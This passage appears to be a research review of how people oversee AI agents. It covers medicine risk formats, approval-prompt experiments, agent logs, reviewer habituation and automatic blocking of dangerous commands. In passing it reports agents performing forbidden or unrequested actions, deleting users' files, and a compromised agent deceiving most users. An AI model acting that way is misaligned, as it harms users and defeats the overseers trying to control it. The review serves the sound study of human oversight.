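The picture is often an icon array, a grid of perhaps 100 small figures with the affected people in a different colour. Because it also shows the people who escape harm, it counteracts denominator neglect, the tendency to notice the number of cases and ignore the size of the group. Benda and colleagues cite a strong study by Tait and colleagues in which people answered questions about a drug's effects better from icon arrays than from rates in a table or in text. A designer can misuse the format by showing only the affected people, and Ancker and colleagues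 list such arrays among the formats that change how large a risk seems.

### The drug facts box

Lisa Schwartz and Steven Woloshin developed the drug facts box, the best-known attempt to fit these lessons into a small space. This one-page table shows, for one use of a medicine, how many people benefited and how many suffered each harm. They and their colleague Gilbert Welch tested it in randomised trials. According to *Navigating the Prescription Drug Information System*, consumers who received the box understood more and made better-informed choices than those who received standard drug information.

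The same paper gives the example of aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease. According to the drug's box, the two main trials, taken together, showed no meaningful difference from a placebo in memory, reasoning or functioning. The box also lists numbers for serious harms, including swelling or bleeding in the brain. A reader can see from one table that the drug offers little benefit and may do harm. Woloshin, a co-author of the paper, leads the foundation that owns the copyright in this box, so the paper's favourable summary of it doesn't come from a neutral party.

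It is also uncertain why the box works. *Risk communication in tables versus text* notes that an earlier experiment compared fact boxes with official leaflets that were long, hard to read and did not give the same facts about benefits and harms. The box may have done better because of its content, its layout or its length. There is little independent evidence. *Efficacy of Three Numerical Presentation Formats on Lay People’s Comprehension* reports that a guideline on health information found only two small, usable randomised trials of fact boxes. Both favoured the boxes, but the guideline made no clear recommendation.

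Layout alone probably explains little of the benefit. Benda and colleagues found conflicting results from studies that compared the same rates in a table and in ordinary text. One strong study found no difference, and another by the same team found the table better. Yang and colleagues describe a comparison with 80 people in which a section of headlines at the top of a leaflet did not make information easier to find or understand, although people liked the section.

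The case for numbers is much stronger, because the trials of "common" and "rare" changed nothing else. A comparison serves a more basic purpose by showing how much of the risk comes from the drug. If a leaflet says 10 in 100 people get headaches on a drug and 9 in 100 get them on a placebo, the drug accounts for only one of the ten. *Alternative package leaflets improve people’s understanding of drug side effects* tested fact boxes and a text with numbers against a standard leaflet. It asked people how often side effects occurred and whether the drug caused them, and the alternatives improved understanding.

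Finally, the box reports outcomes that matter to the reader, such as memory. An example from UNC shows why counting events isn't enough. If 100,000 people took a certain medicine, 2,250 fewer would have a heart attack or stroke, while 14,000 would have a dry mouth, 7,000 would have headaches and two would suffer muscle damage. The harms outnumber the benefits by about nine to one, but most people would gladly accept a dry mouth to avoid a stroke.

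Short formats can work very well for simple messages. Yang and colleagues report a test, with 710 consumers, of a label for naloxone, a medicine that reverses opioid overdoses. About 96% recognised a suspected overdose and 98% knew to give the first dose, but only 81% got the whole sequence right (checking, giving the medicine and calling for help). A label for a contraceptive pill scored at least 95% on ten of its eleven main points. On the other point, 89% understood that women who have had a blood clot shouldn't take the pill, and an average score would have hidden this mistake, the one most likely to hurt someone.

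### Four questions for a one-line explanation

These studies suggest four questions to ask of any short statement of risk:

- **Size.** How much will change, in numbers, and out of how many?
- **Comparison.** What would happen otherwise? For a medicine this means a placebo or another treatment. For a command it means refusing or using a safer alternative.
- **Severity.** What would the loss mean to the person deciding?
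- **Reversibility.** Can anyone undo it?

The evidence is strongest for size. Support for severity comes partly from osteoporosis research. *Beyond Fracture Probability* reports that patients with a fracture risk of 20% or more, which doctors consider high, often see it as low or intermediate, and it recommends explaining the consequences of a fracture as well as its probability. The medical trials hardly tested reversibility, but it belongs on the list because a wrong approval does much more harm when there is no backup.

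Most of the statements in this table leave at least one question open. The last three describe `git clean -fdx` in a folder with 212 untracked or ignored files:

| Statement | Size | Comparison | Severity | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Doubles the risk of a blood clot" | No | Only as a ratio | Names the harm | No |
| "Constipation is common" | Only a label | No | Names the harm | No |
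| "Clean up leftover build files" | No | No | No | No |
| "Permanently deletes 3 files you wrote today" | Yes, for the user's own files | No | Yes | Yes |
| "Permanently deletes 212 files, including 3 you wrote today; `git stash --all` would save them" | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

At 15 words, the last line exceeds Anthropic's ten-word limit for descriptions, but not by much.

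## Experiments with people who review agent actions

In several experiments from 2026, researchers showed people what an agent wanted to do, or had just done, and measured whether they understood the action and noticed problems. Most of these experiments are small, but the task is much more like answering an approval prompt than reading a consent form or medicine leaflet is.

### Four screens for the same request

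In the experiment that most resembles ordinary approval, Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to decide whether to let an agent go ahead with an action. Each volunteer used one of four screens, with 20 people per screen, and made 12 decisions, for a total of 960. Half of the requested actions were harmless, and the other half would have broken a restriction the user had set at the start.

Reviewers could see some violations in the request itself, such as a transfer to a forbidden recipient. They could see others only by connecting several steps. In the invoice task, for example, the user had allowed "summary totals only", but the agent had filled report.csv with raw invoice rows.

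The simplest screen was a conventional approval prompt with a short description of the action, much like a one-line explanation. The next screen added the exact details of the tool call. The log screen also showed the user's original restriction and a chronological list of everything the agent had done.

The consequence screen contained the same facts as the log but organized them around what would happen if the reviewer approved the action. The user's restriction came first, in the user's own words. Below it, the screen showed the file's history beside the exact transfer awaiting approval. A statement just above the buttons read "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows" and added that the agent would now send that file to the auditor. The statement didn't call this a violation, so reviewers still had to compare it with the restriction. They could also open the event records behind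 the statement. These records came from software that tracked the agent's actions, not from the agent's own description.

### What people understood and approved

| Screen | Tested comprehension | Unsafe approval rate | Legitimate approval rate | Gap between the rates | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 57.1% | 55.0% | 91.7% | 37 points | 16.3 s |
| Exact action | 67.9% | 43.3% | 90.0% | 47 points | 23.4 s |
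| Log | 76.7% | 32.5% | 87.5% | 55 points | 38.6 s |
| Consequence | 81.7% | 24.2% | 85.8% | 62 points | 33.2 s |

People who saw only a short description approved more than half of the harmful requests. They approved far more of the harmless ones, so the description helped them somewhat to tell the two apart, but much less than the other screens did.

Most of the improvement came from more information. The unsafe approval rate fell by 31 percentage points between the simplest screen and the consequence screen. The log alone accounted for 22.5 of those points, and for about 80% of the gain in comprehension.

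The experiment can't show which information mattered most, because the log screen introduced the user's restriction and the agent's history together. Reviewers with the two simpler screens didn't see the restriction, so they couldn't compare the request with it. None of the four screens added only the restriction, for example by repeating "summary totals only" beside the request. Doing so might provide a good part of the benefit, at least for violations that are visible in the request.

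The comprehension scores are also hard to interpret across all four screens. Hossain and colleagues don't describe their questions. If some were about where a file came from, people with the short description could only guess. A score of 57.1% may therefore mean that people misunderstood the description, or that they understood it but it didn't contain the answer. The comparison between the log and the consequence screen avoids this problem because both contained the same facts.

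Reviewers spent about twice as long on each decision with the consequence screen as with the short description, and they rated the work as more demanding (43.0 versus 27.3 on a standard workload questionnaire). At the median times, reviewing 60 prompts in a coding session would take roughly 33 minutes instead of 16.

### How much the consequence statement added

Reviewers approved 29 of 120 harmful requests with the consequence screen and 39 of 120 with the log. After adjusting for differences between people and scenarios, Hossain and colleagues estimated that the consequence screen lowered the unsafe approval rate by 7.9 percentage points. If their statistical model is right, there is a 95% probability that the true difference lies between 19.7 points lower and 3.8 points higher (the 95% credible interval). The screen probably helped, but the data are also compatible with no benefit or slight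 harm.

The effect on comprehension is similarly uncertain. The adjusted gain was 5.1 points, with an interval from a loss of 4.1 points to a gain of 14.8. Legitimate approvals may have fallen by 1.7 points, but the interval runs from a loss of 10.9 points to a gain of 7.5. The evidence for faster decisions is a little stronger. People took about 5.4 seconds less than with the log, and the interval just excludes zero.

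Even a clear advantage for the consequence screen would not have shown that the statement itself was responsible, because the screen also rearranged the history and highlighted the relevant events, either of which could have helped.

The advantage disappeared for violations that depended on several linked steps, where reviewers approved 7 of 30 requests with each screen. Hossain and colleagues suggest that one statement may be too compressed to explain a chain that passes through several files, and that a diagram or a step-by-step account might work better.

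The results can also be read another way. People with the consequence screen approved 23% of these requests, almost the same as their overall rate of 24%, so a single statement may work about as well for long chains as for other violations. People with the log did unusually well on these requests, approving 23% compared with 33% overall, but with only 30 decisions per screen, this could easily be luck.

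### Volunteers who met harm half the time

With 20 people per screen, a few unusually careful or careless reviewers could shift a group's results noticeably. The 960 decisions don't solve this, because 12 decisions by one person provide less information than one decision each by 12 people. The statistical model accounts for this, which is partly why the intervals are wide. Hossain and colleagues did not preregister their analysis and describe it as exploratory.

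The volunteers were unpaid and came from social media communities. They had nothing of their own at stake, so some may have been less careful than an accountant would be before sending real invoices. But people who volunteer for a 20-minute test without pay may be unusually interested in the subject.

The share of harmful requests probably matters more. When every second request is harmful, reviewers soon learn to be suspicious, and they have little time to become habituated over 12 decisions, unlike a developer who has approved 200 harmless commands in a row. In ordinary use, both approval rates would probably be higher with every screen. The longer screens might lose some of their advantage, since they only work if people read them. Hossain and colleagues recommend that future studies vary how often harmful requests appear.

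The statements on the consequence screen were always correct, but a real product would have to generate them. In a separate test without human reviewers, the tracking software flagged 107 of 120 violations, missed seven and reported insufficient evidence for the other six. When the researchers withheld some of the records, it found only 51 of 80 violations that required connecting several steps.

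The researchers also let this software block actions by itself. Two agents had carried out forbidden actions in 52 and 58 of 120 test runs, and blocking reduced this to 6 and 7. Each agent also completed four fewer of its 120 harmless tasks. For restrictions that software can check, automatic blocking may prevent more harm than an improved prompt, although the people and the software didn't judge the same cases.

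### One-line requests that state what is at stake

A short description can work better when it shows the fact that matters. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested accurate one-line descriptions on 113 people who didn't work in software. Participants supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary for what the user had asked and seven went beyond it.

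In one group, 34 people decided on every action. They approved 94.1% of the necessary actions and 40.3% of the others, a gap of 54 points. They needed only about eight seconds per decision. Their approval rates for the seven unrequested actions were:

| Action described | Approved |
|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88.2% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35.3% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35.3% |
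| Read recent bank transactions | 35.3% |
| Read private messages | 35.3% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32.4% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 20.6% |

The gap is wider than the 37 points for the short description in the invoice experiment, and people took about half as long. Differences between the participants and tasks could explain this, but so could the wording of the lines. "Permanently delete an old work timesheet" includes both the object and the fact that the deletion is permanent, so someone who knows what they asked for can see at once that this wasn't part of it. "Send report.csv to the auditor" contains no similar sign that the action falls outside the request.

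Participants who approved an action in this experiment didn't necessarily misunderstand it. A person may understand the travel insurance perfectly and be glad to have it. Yan therefore distinguishes what the task authorised from what participants wanted, and didn't test comprehension with right and wrong answers.

Participants rated how clearly they understood what each decision allowed, but these ratings revealed little about how they behaved. Another group, of 35 people, first set general rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, and mostly chose "Ask me first". When the assistant asked, they approved 66.8% of the unrequested actions, far more than the group that decided on everything. Yet the two groups' ratings of understanding and control did not differ reliably.

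The comparison of approval rates is imperfect because people with rules saw only the requests that their rules had not settled. They also received 56 requests for actions similar to ones they had answered "Never" to before the simulated day, and they approved 24 of them. They may have reconsidered once they knew the details, or they may have stopped applying their own standard. Yan didn't collect their reasons.

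### How a reasonable process hides mistakes

A longer account of what an agent did can mislead people too. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web and runs code. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company. They mainly judged finished work, so the studies measured whether people could find errors, not whether they would refuse a harmful action in time.

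In the first study, people used the agent's normal display, which listed the plan, each action and summaries of groups of actions beside screenshots of the browser. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six, the agent failed to find the child's ticket price and estimated it. Only three of those participants noticed, and none of the three got the correct answer.

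Participants found the display repetitive and hard to return to after doing something else. Many looked mainly at the final answer and investigated only if it seemed implausible, which an estimated ticket price rarely does.

The second study therefore compared three shorter displays, which the researchers made by hand:

- The flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order, with links to screenshots.
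- The citation display gave a short written justification of the answer, with phrases that people could click to see the evidence.
- The specification display listed the requirements that the answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made, such as that the family would bring no guests.

People recognised 39% of wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the citation display and 65% with the specification. These differences are only suggestive, because each display came with different tasks and some tasks may have been easier. People also took longest with the specification, almost nine minutes per task compared with six and a half with the other two.

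Participants' comments help explain why they missed errors. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable. One believed the result because "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical." But a logical plan can still produce a wrong answer. "Look up the child's ticket price" is a sensible step, but a summary at that level looks the same whether the agent finds the price, reads the wrong row or guesses.

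The same weakness affects the line "Clean up leftover build files". This is a sensible step when a project won't compile, so a user who judges only whether the step belongs in the process will approve it. The harm comes from how the command carries out the step.

Supervising an agent may also narrow what people look at. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) examined websites with manipulative designs, such as trick questions and settings that favour the company. People who supervised an agent avoided more of these designs than people who browsed alone. But they concentrated on the agent's chosen path, found the work more mentally demanding and became less aware of the manipulation.

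### Faster and more confident, but no better at finding errors

For their third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the specification with the agent's full record. The new display marked each requirement with a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross. Every requirement and assumption linked to the relevant screenshots and passages. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this display and four with the original one. Half of the answers were wrong.

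| | Original display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Judged correctly, all answers | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Wrong answers recognised | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Average time when people found an error | 271 s | 230 s |
| Confidence after finding an error (1–7) | 3.54 | 4.23 |
| Confidence after missing an error | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Confidence after accepting a correct answer | 5.05 | 4.71 |

Based on counts calculated from the published averages, people recognised the same number of wrong answers with both displays. The small rise in accuracy came entirely from two correct answers that they rejected with the original display but accepted with the new one.

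Participants who found an error did so about 40 seconds faster with the new display, probably because the links took them straight to the evidence. Even this gain is uncertain, since the interval around the estimate includes zero.

The change in confidence is more troubling. With the original display, people who wrongly accepted an answer were much less confident than people who rightly accepted one (3.64 against 5.05), so low confidence was a useful reason to check again. With the new display, the two groups were about equally confident (4.82 against 4.71), so low confidence was no longer a sign of a mistake. These averages rest on only 11 missed errors per display, and the effect may be much smaller than it appears.

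Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green ticks misled participants. The ticks were based on the agent's own reasoning, so a requirement also got a tick when that reasoning wrongly counted it as met. Participants often checked the parts where the right answer was obvious, such as the arithmetic, and missed the error elsewhere. They could also use a browser freely with both displays, and many redid the task. This may have hidden a difference in accuracy that would appear when people have less time.

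Reviewers' confidence improved in the invoice experiment. Hossain and colleagues measured it with the Brier score, which penalises people for being sure and wrong. Lower scores are better, and always answering "50%" gives a score of 0.25. Reviewers scored 0.210 with the short description, 0.164 with the log and 0.143 with the consequence screen. The consequence statement described a recorded effect and left reviewers to reach their own verdict, whereas a green tick gives them one. That could explain why the results differ, though no experiment has compared the two approaches directly.

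### Errors that a diagram can expose

An account of the agent's process can still help when the mistake is visible in it. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Review to Reuse*, gave 20 regular users of AI agents a diagram of what an agent had done. Each box was a step, such as reading a file or posting a message, and people could open it to see its inputs and outputs. For comparison, the same people reviewed tasks with only the chat, a progress list and the results.

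With the diagram, participants answered 82% of questions correctly, compared with 57% without it. They also felt they understood the process better (4.47 out of 5, compared with 3.88).

Participants correctly judged that the task had failed in 15 of 23 sessions with the diagram and 7 of 23 without it. The benefit depended heavily on the kind of error. In one task, the agent posted the irrelevant news articles to a chat channel and filed the relevant ones in a spreadsheet, the reverse of what the user wanted. The diagram showed each group of articles going to the wrong place. Five of the six people who had the diagram noticed the error, compared with one of the six who didn't.

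In another task, the agent accepted a job applicant from a fictional place as living in Europe. The diagram correctly showed that the agent had screened the applicant, so people had to question a detail within that step to find the error. Only three of six people with the diagram noticed it, compared with two of six without the diagram. These groups are tiny, but the pattern fits the aquarium task. A diagram makes it much easier to notice a missing or misdirected step than a step the agent performed badly.

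People did best when they compared sources, for example by checking the user's request against the spreadsheet. They were right in 17 of 23 sessions when they did this, but in 1 of 10 when they looked only at the output. One participant saw three CVs in the folder and three entries in the results, and assumed that everything had worked. Wu and colleagues didn't assign people to compare sources, so those who did may simply have been more careful.

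A more serious limitation is that every task participants reviewed contained an error, so someone who called every task a failure would have scored 100%. The diagram may have helped people tell good work from bad, or it may just have given them more things to object to. To find out which, the experiment would need to include correctly completed tasks and measure how often participants approved them (the legitimate approval rate).

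### Explaining a spreadsheet in one's own words

*Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* tested whether people could explain what an agent had done, which is a different skill from recognising an error. Sixteen people were asked to explain the agent's work after each of two financial tasks. In one task, the agent made all its changes at once and then summarised them. In the other, it paused after each important change and showed an explanation, the formula and the cells involved. Users could ask questions or correct that step before the agent continued.

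Explanations contained an average of 4.38 relevant details, such as steps, reasons and formulas, when participants used the step-by-step agent, compared with 2.94 when they used the ordinary one. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Participants also found it easier to identify what had changed and felt more in control with the step-by-step agent.

The score counts details whether or not they are correct. The step-by-step agent had also just shown people the names of formulas and the reasons for changes, so some of the extra detail may have been repetition.

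Richer explanations did not lead to clearly better spreadsheets. Participants met 53% of the task requirements with the step-by-step agent and 50% with the ordinary one. They also detected slightly more problems per session with the step-by-step agent (2.12 versus 1.75), but that count included problems the software had pointed out. The researchers conclude that taking part in the work lets people catch errors that a later review would miss. Several participants described such cases, but the overall counts provide only weak support for this conclusion.

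Trust may also make participants check less carefully. One said that, because they trusted the step-by-step agent more, they "didn't feel the need to be as thorough". Checking less is reasonable if an agent has proved reliable, but the step-by-step agent's results were barely better.

### Missed errors and untested sentences

Even with the most informative displays, people missed far too many errors for their review to be reliable. They approved 24% of harmful requests with the consequence screen, accepted 46% of wrong answers with the ticks and links, and misjudged 35% of failed tasks with the diagram. The tasks differ too much to rank the displays by these figures.

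People's sense of understanding or control was also a poor measure of how well they reviewed in these experiments. It rose with the diagram, where error detection also improved, but it also rose with the step-by-step spreadsheet agent, where results hardly changed. In Yan's experiment, it stayed about the same even though approval of unrequested actions differed greatly. The displays that improved detection most made a decisive fact visible, such as the origin of an attachment or a message going to the wrong place. The account based on the effort of checking would predict this.

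None of these experiments deliberately gave some reviewers a false summary and others a true one. Hossain and colleagues call for such a test because a confident but incorrect consequence statement could lead people to approve actions they would otherwise question. Some indirect evidence supports this concern. In the first study with Magentic-UI, the agent's record listed three items added to a restaurant order, but the browser showed only two. The participant read the record and believed it. More broadly, in *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found that only 8.6% of 303 people noticed when a compromised agent deceived them.

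*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) asked people to review code written by an agent, and varied whether the code contained a defect and whether the automatic checks shown to participants exposed it. A controlled test of approval prompts could use a similar design. Researchers could vary whether the command is harmful and whether its one-line explanation reveals the harm, then measure how often people approve the command in each condition.

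The experiments also didn't isolate the effect of the one-line explanation. The consequence statement appeared alongside much other evidence on the screen, and Yan gave every group the same descriptions. So no one has directly compared a line stating a command's purpose with a line stating its consequences. Such a test would need to run long enough, with few enough harmful requests, for people to get used to clicking "Yes".

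## What developers approve in practice

A reviewer who makes only twelve decisions has little time to form a habit, but someone who uses a product every day may answer the same kind of prompt thousands of times. Phones and web browsers showed people repeated prompts long before agents did, and researchers measured how often users read short security messages and what they understood from them.

### Permission screens on Android phones

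In 2011, Android phones listed an app's permissions on the last screen before installation. Each permission had a large category heading, such as "Services that cost you money", and a smaller label, such as "directly call phone numbers". Users could accept the whole list or cancel. *Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha and colleagues, 2012) tested whether people noticed the list and, separately, whether they understood it.

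To measure attention in a lab study, researchers asked 25 people to install a coupon app on their own phones and didn't mention permissions. One person had never installed an app without help, so the results cover the other 24. Four (17%) looked at the permissions, ten didn't look but knew the screen listed them, and ten didn't know they were there. Three of the ten who knew about them said they had stopped looking. About 90% of apps showed these warnings, so habituation is a likely reason. In an online survey of 308 users, a similar share, 17.5%, said they had looked at permissions the last time they installed an app.

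The survey also asked what particular permissions allowed an app to do. Of the 302 people who answered three questions, only eight got all three right, and the average score was 21%. An answer counted as right only if it included every correct option and no wrong ones, though about half of the answers included at least one correct option. People who said they had looked at permissions scored 30%, and the others scored 19%. Persuading more people to read the list would therefore have solved only part of the problem.

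For the permission to call phone numbers, 35% correctly chose "Place phone calls", but 32% thought the app could charge purchases to their credit card. Felt and colleagues suspect that people relied on the heading about money, which was in much larger type. A broad description such as "Clean up leftover build files" above a precise command could mislead users in the same way.

### Browser warnings and consent dialogs

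People ignored some browser warnings much more than others. Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, recorded what users did after 25.4 million warnings in Chrome and Firefox, mostly in May and June 2013. Some warnings concerned sites that spread malicious software (malware) or trick people into revealing passwords (phishing). SSL warnings appear when the browser can't verify that a site is what it claims to be. The shares of warnings that users clicked past were:

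| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| SSL | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Chrome users obeyed malware warnings much more often than SSL warnings. Among the Chrome installations that showed each type, the average was about three malware warnings and four SSL warnings in roughly a month, so frequency alone doesn't explain the gap. The warnings differed more in accuracy. Malware warnings were almost always right, while many SSL warnings appeared because a harmless site had set up its security incorrectly. People who have continued past several false alarms reasonably expect the next one to be false too. Approval prompts resemble SSL warnings in this respect, because most of the commands that need approval are harmless.

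Users also showed signs of habituation to SSL warnings. The most common type in Chrome made up 56% of the total. Users clicked past it 82% of the time, and about half of those clicks came within 1.7 seconds. Warnings about expired certificates were rarer, at 18% of the total. Users clicked past these 57% of the time, and about half of those clicks came within 2.7 seconds. Akhawe and Felt attribute the difference in speed to warning fatigue, but also note that an expired certificate may surprise people because it often appears on a site that used to work.

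Chrome stated the specific error in the main warning, and users responded differently to different errors. Firefox put it in a second dialog, where the type of error had little effect on what users did. Users clicked "Help me understand" on only 1.6% of Chrome's SSL warnings, and nobody opened the technical details in Firefox. Research on consent forms also found that most people didn't open further details.

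Technical skill may not make people more likely to heed warnings. Linux users clicked past 35% of Firefox's phishing warnings, compared with 9% for Windows users. Using Linux is only a rough sign of expertise, and the pattern didn't hold for every warning, but these figures give no reason to assume that developers will be more careful than other people.

People can also accept a dialog out of habit because of how it looks. In *Trained to accept?* (2010), Böhme and Köpsell showed 12 versions of a consent dialog to 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. The more the dialog resembled a software licence agreement, the more blindly people accepted it. Polite requests and buttons that presented the choice as voluntary reduced acceptance, apparently because they made the dialog look less like the ones people were used to clicking through.

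*Multiple Purposes, Multiple Problems* (Machuletz and Böhme, 2020) reports a later experiment with 150 university students, in which a highlighted default button made people accept more uses of their data and remember less accurately what they had accepted. If the same habits apply to agents, developers will often approve `git clean -fdx` as quickly as `npm test` when the two prompts look the same.

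### 97% of prompts and 61% of plans

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). But they reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval.

Anthropic acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, but takes the 97% approval rate as a sign that many users approve by reflex. The figure alone is weak evidence for this, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of commands if one in 100 were harmful.

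The contrast with plans is more informative, but it has several possible explanations. A task may have one plan and dozens of commands, so users have less chance to become habituated to plans. Plans also contain more information. Wang and colleagues class them, along with previews of file changes, as the most informative displays agents offer.

A plan also concerns the user's goal, which developers care about and can judge. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026 about why they interrupted agents. The most common reasons were that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction (65%), had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%), or had changed more than they asked for (51%). Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. A plan can reveal a misunderstanding or a poor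 approach before work begins, which a single command rarely does.

Finally, plans may be wrong or incomplete more often than commands are. Developers can also reject a plan in order to improve it, as when one asks the agent why it needs two classes where one might do, so some of the 39% are probably requests for a better draft. To find out how much of the difference comes from attention, researchers would need to have experts judge a sample of plans and commands, then compare the share of each that users rejected with the share they should have rejected.

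The 97% also leaves out commands that never produced a prompt. According to Anthropic, 62% of users had at some point switched off permission checks or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions started with the checks off. Half of active command-line users had written their own rule allowing some commands in advance. Many of these rules allowed anything run through Python or a similar program, which is nearly the same as allowing everything. The remaining prompts may be for riskier commands than average, but they may also go to more patient users, so the direction of the bias is unclear.

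Accounts of agents damaging or mishandling users' files include cases where approval prompts were switched off and cases where they were uninformative. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports and found that 80 involved automatic approval of every action, which some users chose to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31 reports, the prompt showed the command but not its effect on files. For example, `python3 setup.py` is short and looks routine, but it runs whatever code setup.py contains. These reports can't show how often approvals go wrong, because people rarely report a session in which nothing went wrong.

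### Where developers direct their attention

Developers who check an agent's code carefully don't necessarily check its actions. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review, as did 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code. Among the seven types of action, the share was highest for access to the internet or connected tools (36%) and lowest for reading passwords or other sensitive files (21%).

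Developers who knew about the risks weren't more careful. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The association remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which they did because heavy users might both hear of more problems and approve more actions. These habits were self-reported, and a quick approval can be sensible for a familiar command.

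Practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described becoming less careful over time and clicking through familiar prompts out of habit, but they also skipped review when they were short of time. A long record of approvals may therefore be weak evidence that a user trusts the agent, and it could be a mistake for software to treat that record as permission to ask less often.

Interviews help explain where the missing attention goes. In July and August 2025, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of whom worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The developers put a lot of effort into planning and into reviewing finished work, but they rarely watched the agent's log while it was running. To save time when reviewing, they relied on four shortcuts:

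- They judged the work by the plan, assuming that the agent had followed it.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed summaries, outputs and lists of changes for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent when they didn't know the subject themselves.

One developer who relied on plans said, "I don't care what it does in between." Another released a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, after reading every line and deciding the code "looked legit". Others were much stricter, and one insisted on understanding every line of code in a serious project.

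Users take a risk when they judge an action at an approval prompt by the plan they already approved. A user who has approved a plan to remove old build files may feel they have already agreed to `git clean -fdx`, although the plan didn't mention the other files the command would delete.

Live supervision was more common in the survey by Wu and colleagues, where 57% of developers said they watched the agent's output and stepped in when needed. The interviews are older, and the developers interviewed gave agents fairly small tasks, which left less to watch. Longer tasks may make supervision more important but less practical. The 12 researchers and engineers interviewed for *Atlas* (2026) said runs could last 19 hours or more, and they found it hard to tell how the agent's outputs served their goals.

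Catalan, Monderin and colleagues (2026) observed the decline in attention directly, though in only four software engineers. Each used the coding agent Cline to write a script that found and copied data in spreadsheets. Three carefully read the conversation that led to the plan, and the fourth skimmed it. Two looked away from the screen while the agent wrote and ran the code. The paper's title, *I'm Not Reading All of That*, comes from another participant's reaction to the amount of text.

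In a survey immediately afterwards, only two of the four understood what the first function did. None could say how many functions the script contained, but this is less worrying, because a competent reviewer could easily forget the number and still know what the script does.

Public software projects provide larger but less direct evidence of habituation. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes proposed by agents in 2025. The approval rate rose from 27.9% in the earliest tenth of their reviews to 42.4% in the latest tenth. The average number of comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review.

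Yu and colleagues consider habituation the best explanation, partly because approval of code written by people fell over the same months. However, they didn't measure the quality of the agents' code, and all four main agents received updates that year. If the code improved, reviewers would have had good reason to approve more of it and less to comment on, so better code could have produced much the same pattern as habituation.

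### One dangerous command

To test attention directly, researchers need to know which command is harmful. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company. The testers knew they were in a coding study and that someone was evaluating them, but not that the study was about approvals. Partway through each session, the researchers changed the text of one permission prompt to show a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

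Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. An automatic check, which Anthropic calls auto mode, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The published counts also make it possible to calculate how often the two agreed:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic check blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Automatic check allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Testers caught only six of the 116 dangerous commands that the automatic check missed. Requiring approval from both the check and a tester would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%, so human review added almost nothing in this test. People might do better if they saw only the few commands that needed their judgment.

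The unsafe approval rate of 86% is far higher than the 55% that Hossain and colleagues found with a short description. Half of the requests in their experiment were harmful. The testers instead met one dangerous command among many ordinary ones while working on something else, which is much closer to a developer's normal day.

Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They wouldn't have forgotten what they knew about shell commands within a session, so the drop suggests declining attention rather than poorer understanding. However, Anthropic doesn't say how it chose when to show the dangerous command, and testers who reached 50 prompts may have been faster and less careful from the start.

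Habituation during the session can explain only a small part of the problem, because testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands near the beginning. They may have brought the habit of approving from their everyday work. They may also have read the commands without recognising the danger, or recognised it and decided the commands couldn't do any harm in a test.

The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because nobody asked the testers what they thought the command would do, whereas Hossain and colleagues did test comprehension. Some of the 13.6% who refused may not have understood the command either, and may have refused because it looked unfamiliar. Anthropic also doesn't say whether a one-line explanation accompanied the dangerous command, or whether it was accurate. The result is strong evidence that approval prompts often fail, but it doesn't show whether a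 better explanation would have helped.

The researchers could learn much more by asking testers a few questions right after they approve a command. A tester who can't recall the command probably didn't read it. One who recalls it but thinks it was harmless misunderstood it, and one who describes the damage correctly approved it for some other reason.

### How far to trust the comparison

The most obvious objection is that testers had nothing to lose, because they worked in an environment built for the study and not on their own projects. Research on browser warnings gives good reason to take this objection seriously. Akhawe and Felt describe a laboratory study in which 80% of Firefox users clicked past an SSL warning, compared with 33% for a similar warning in ordinary use. 46% of the laboratory participants said they had continued because they felt safe there or wanted to finish the task.

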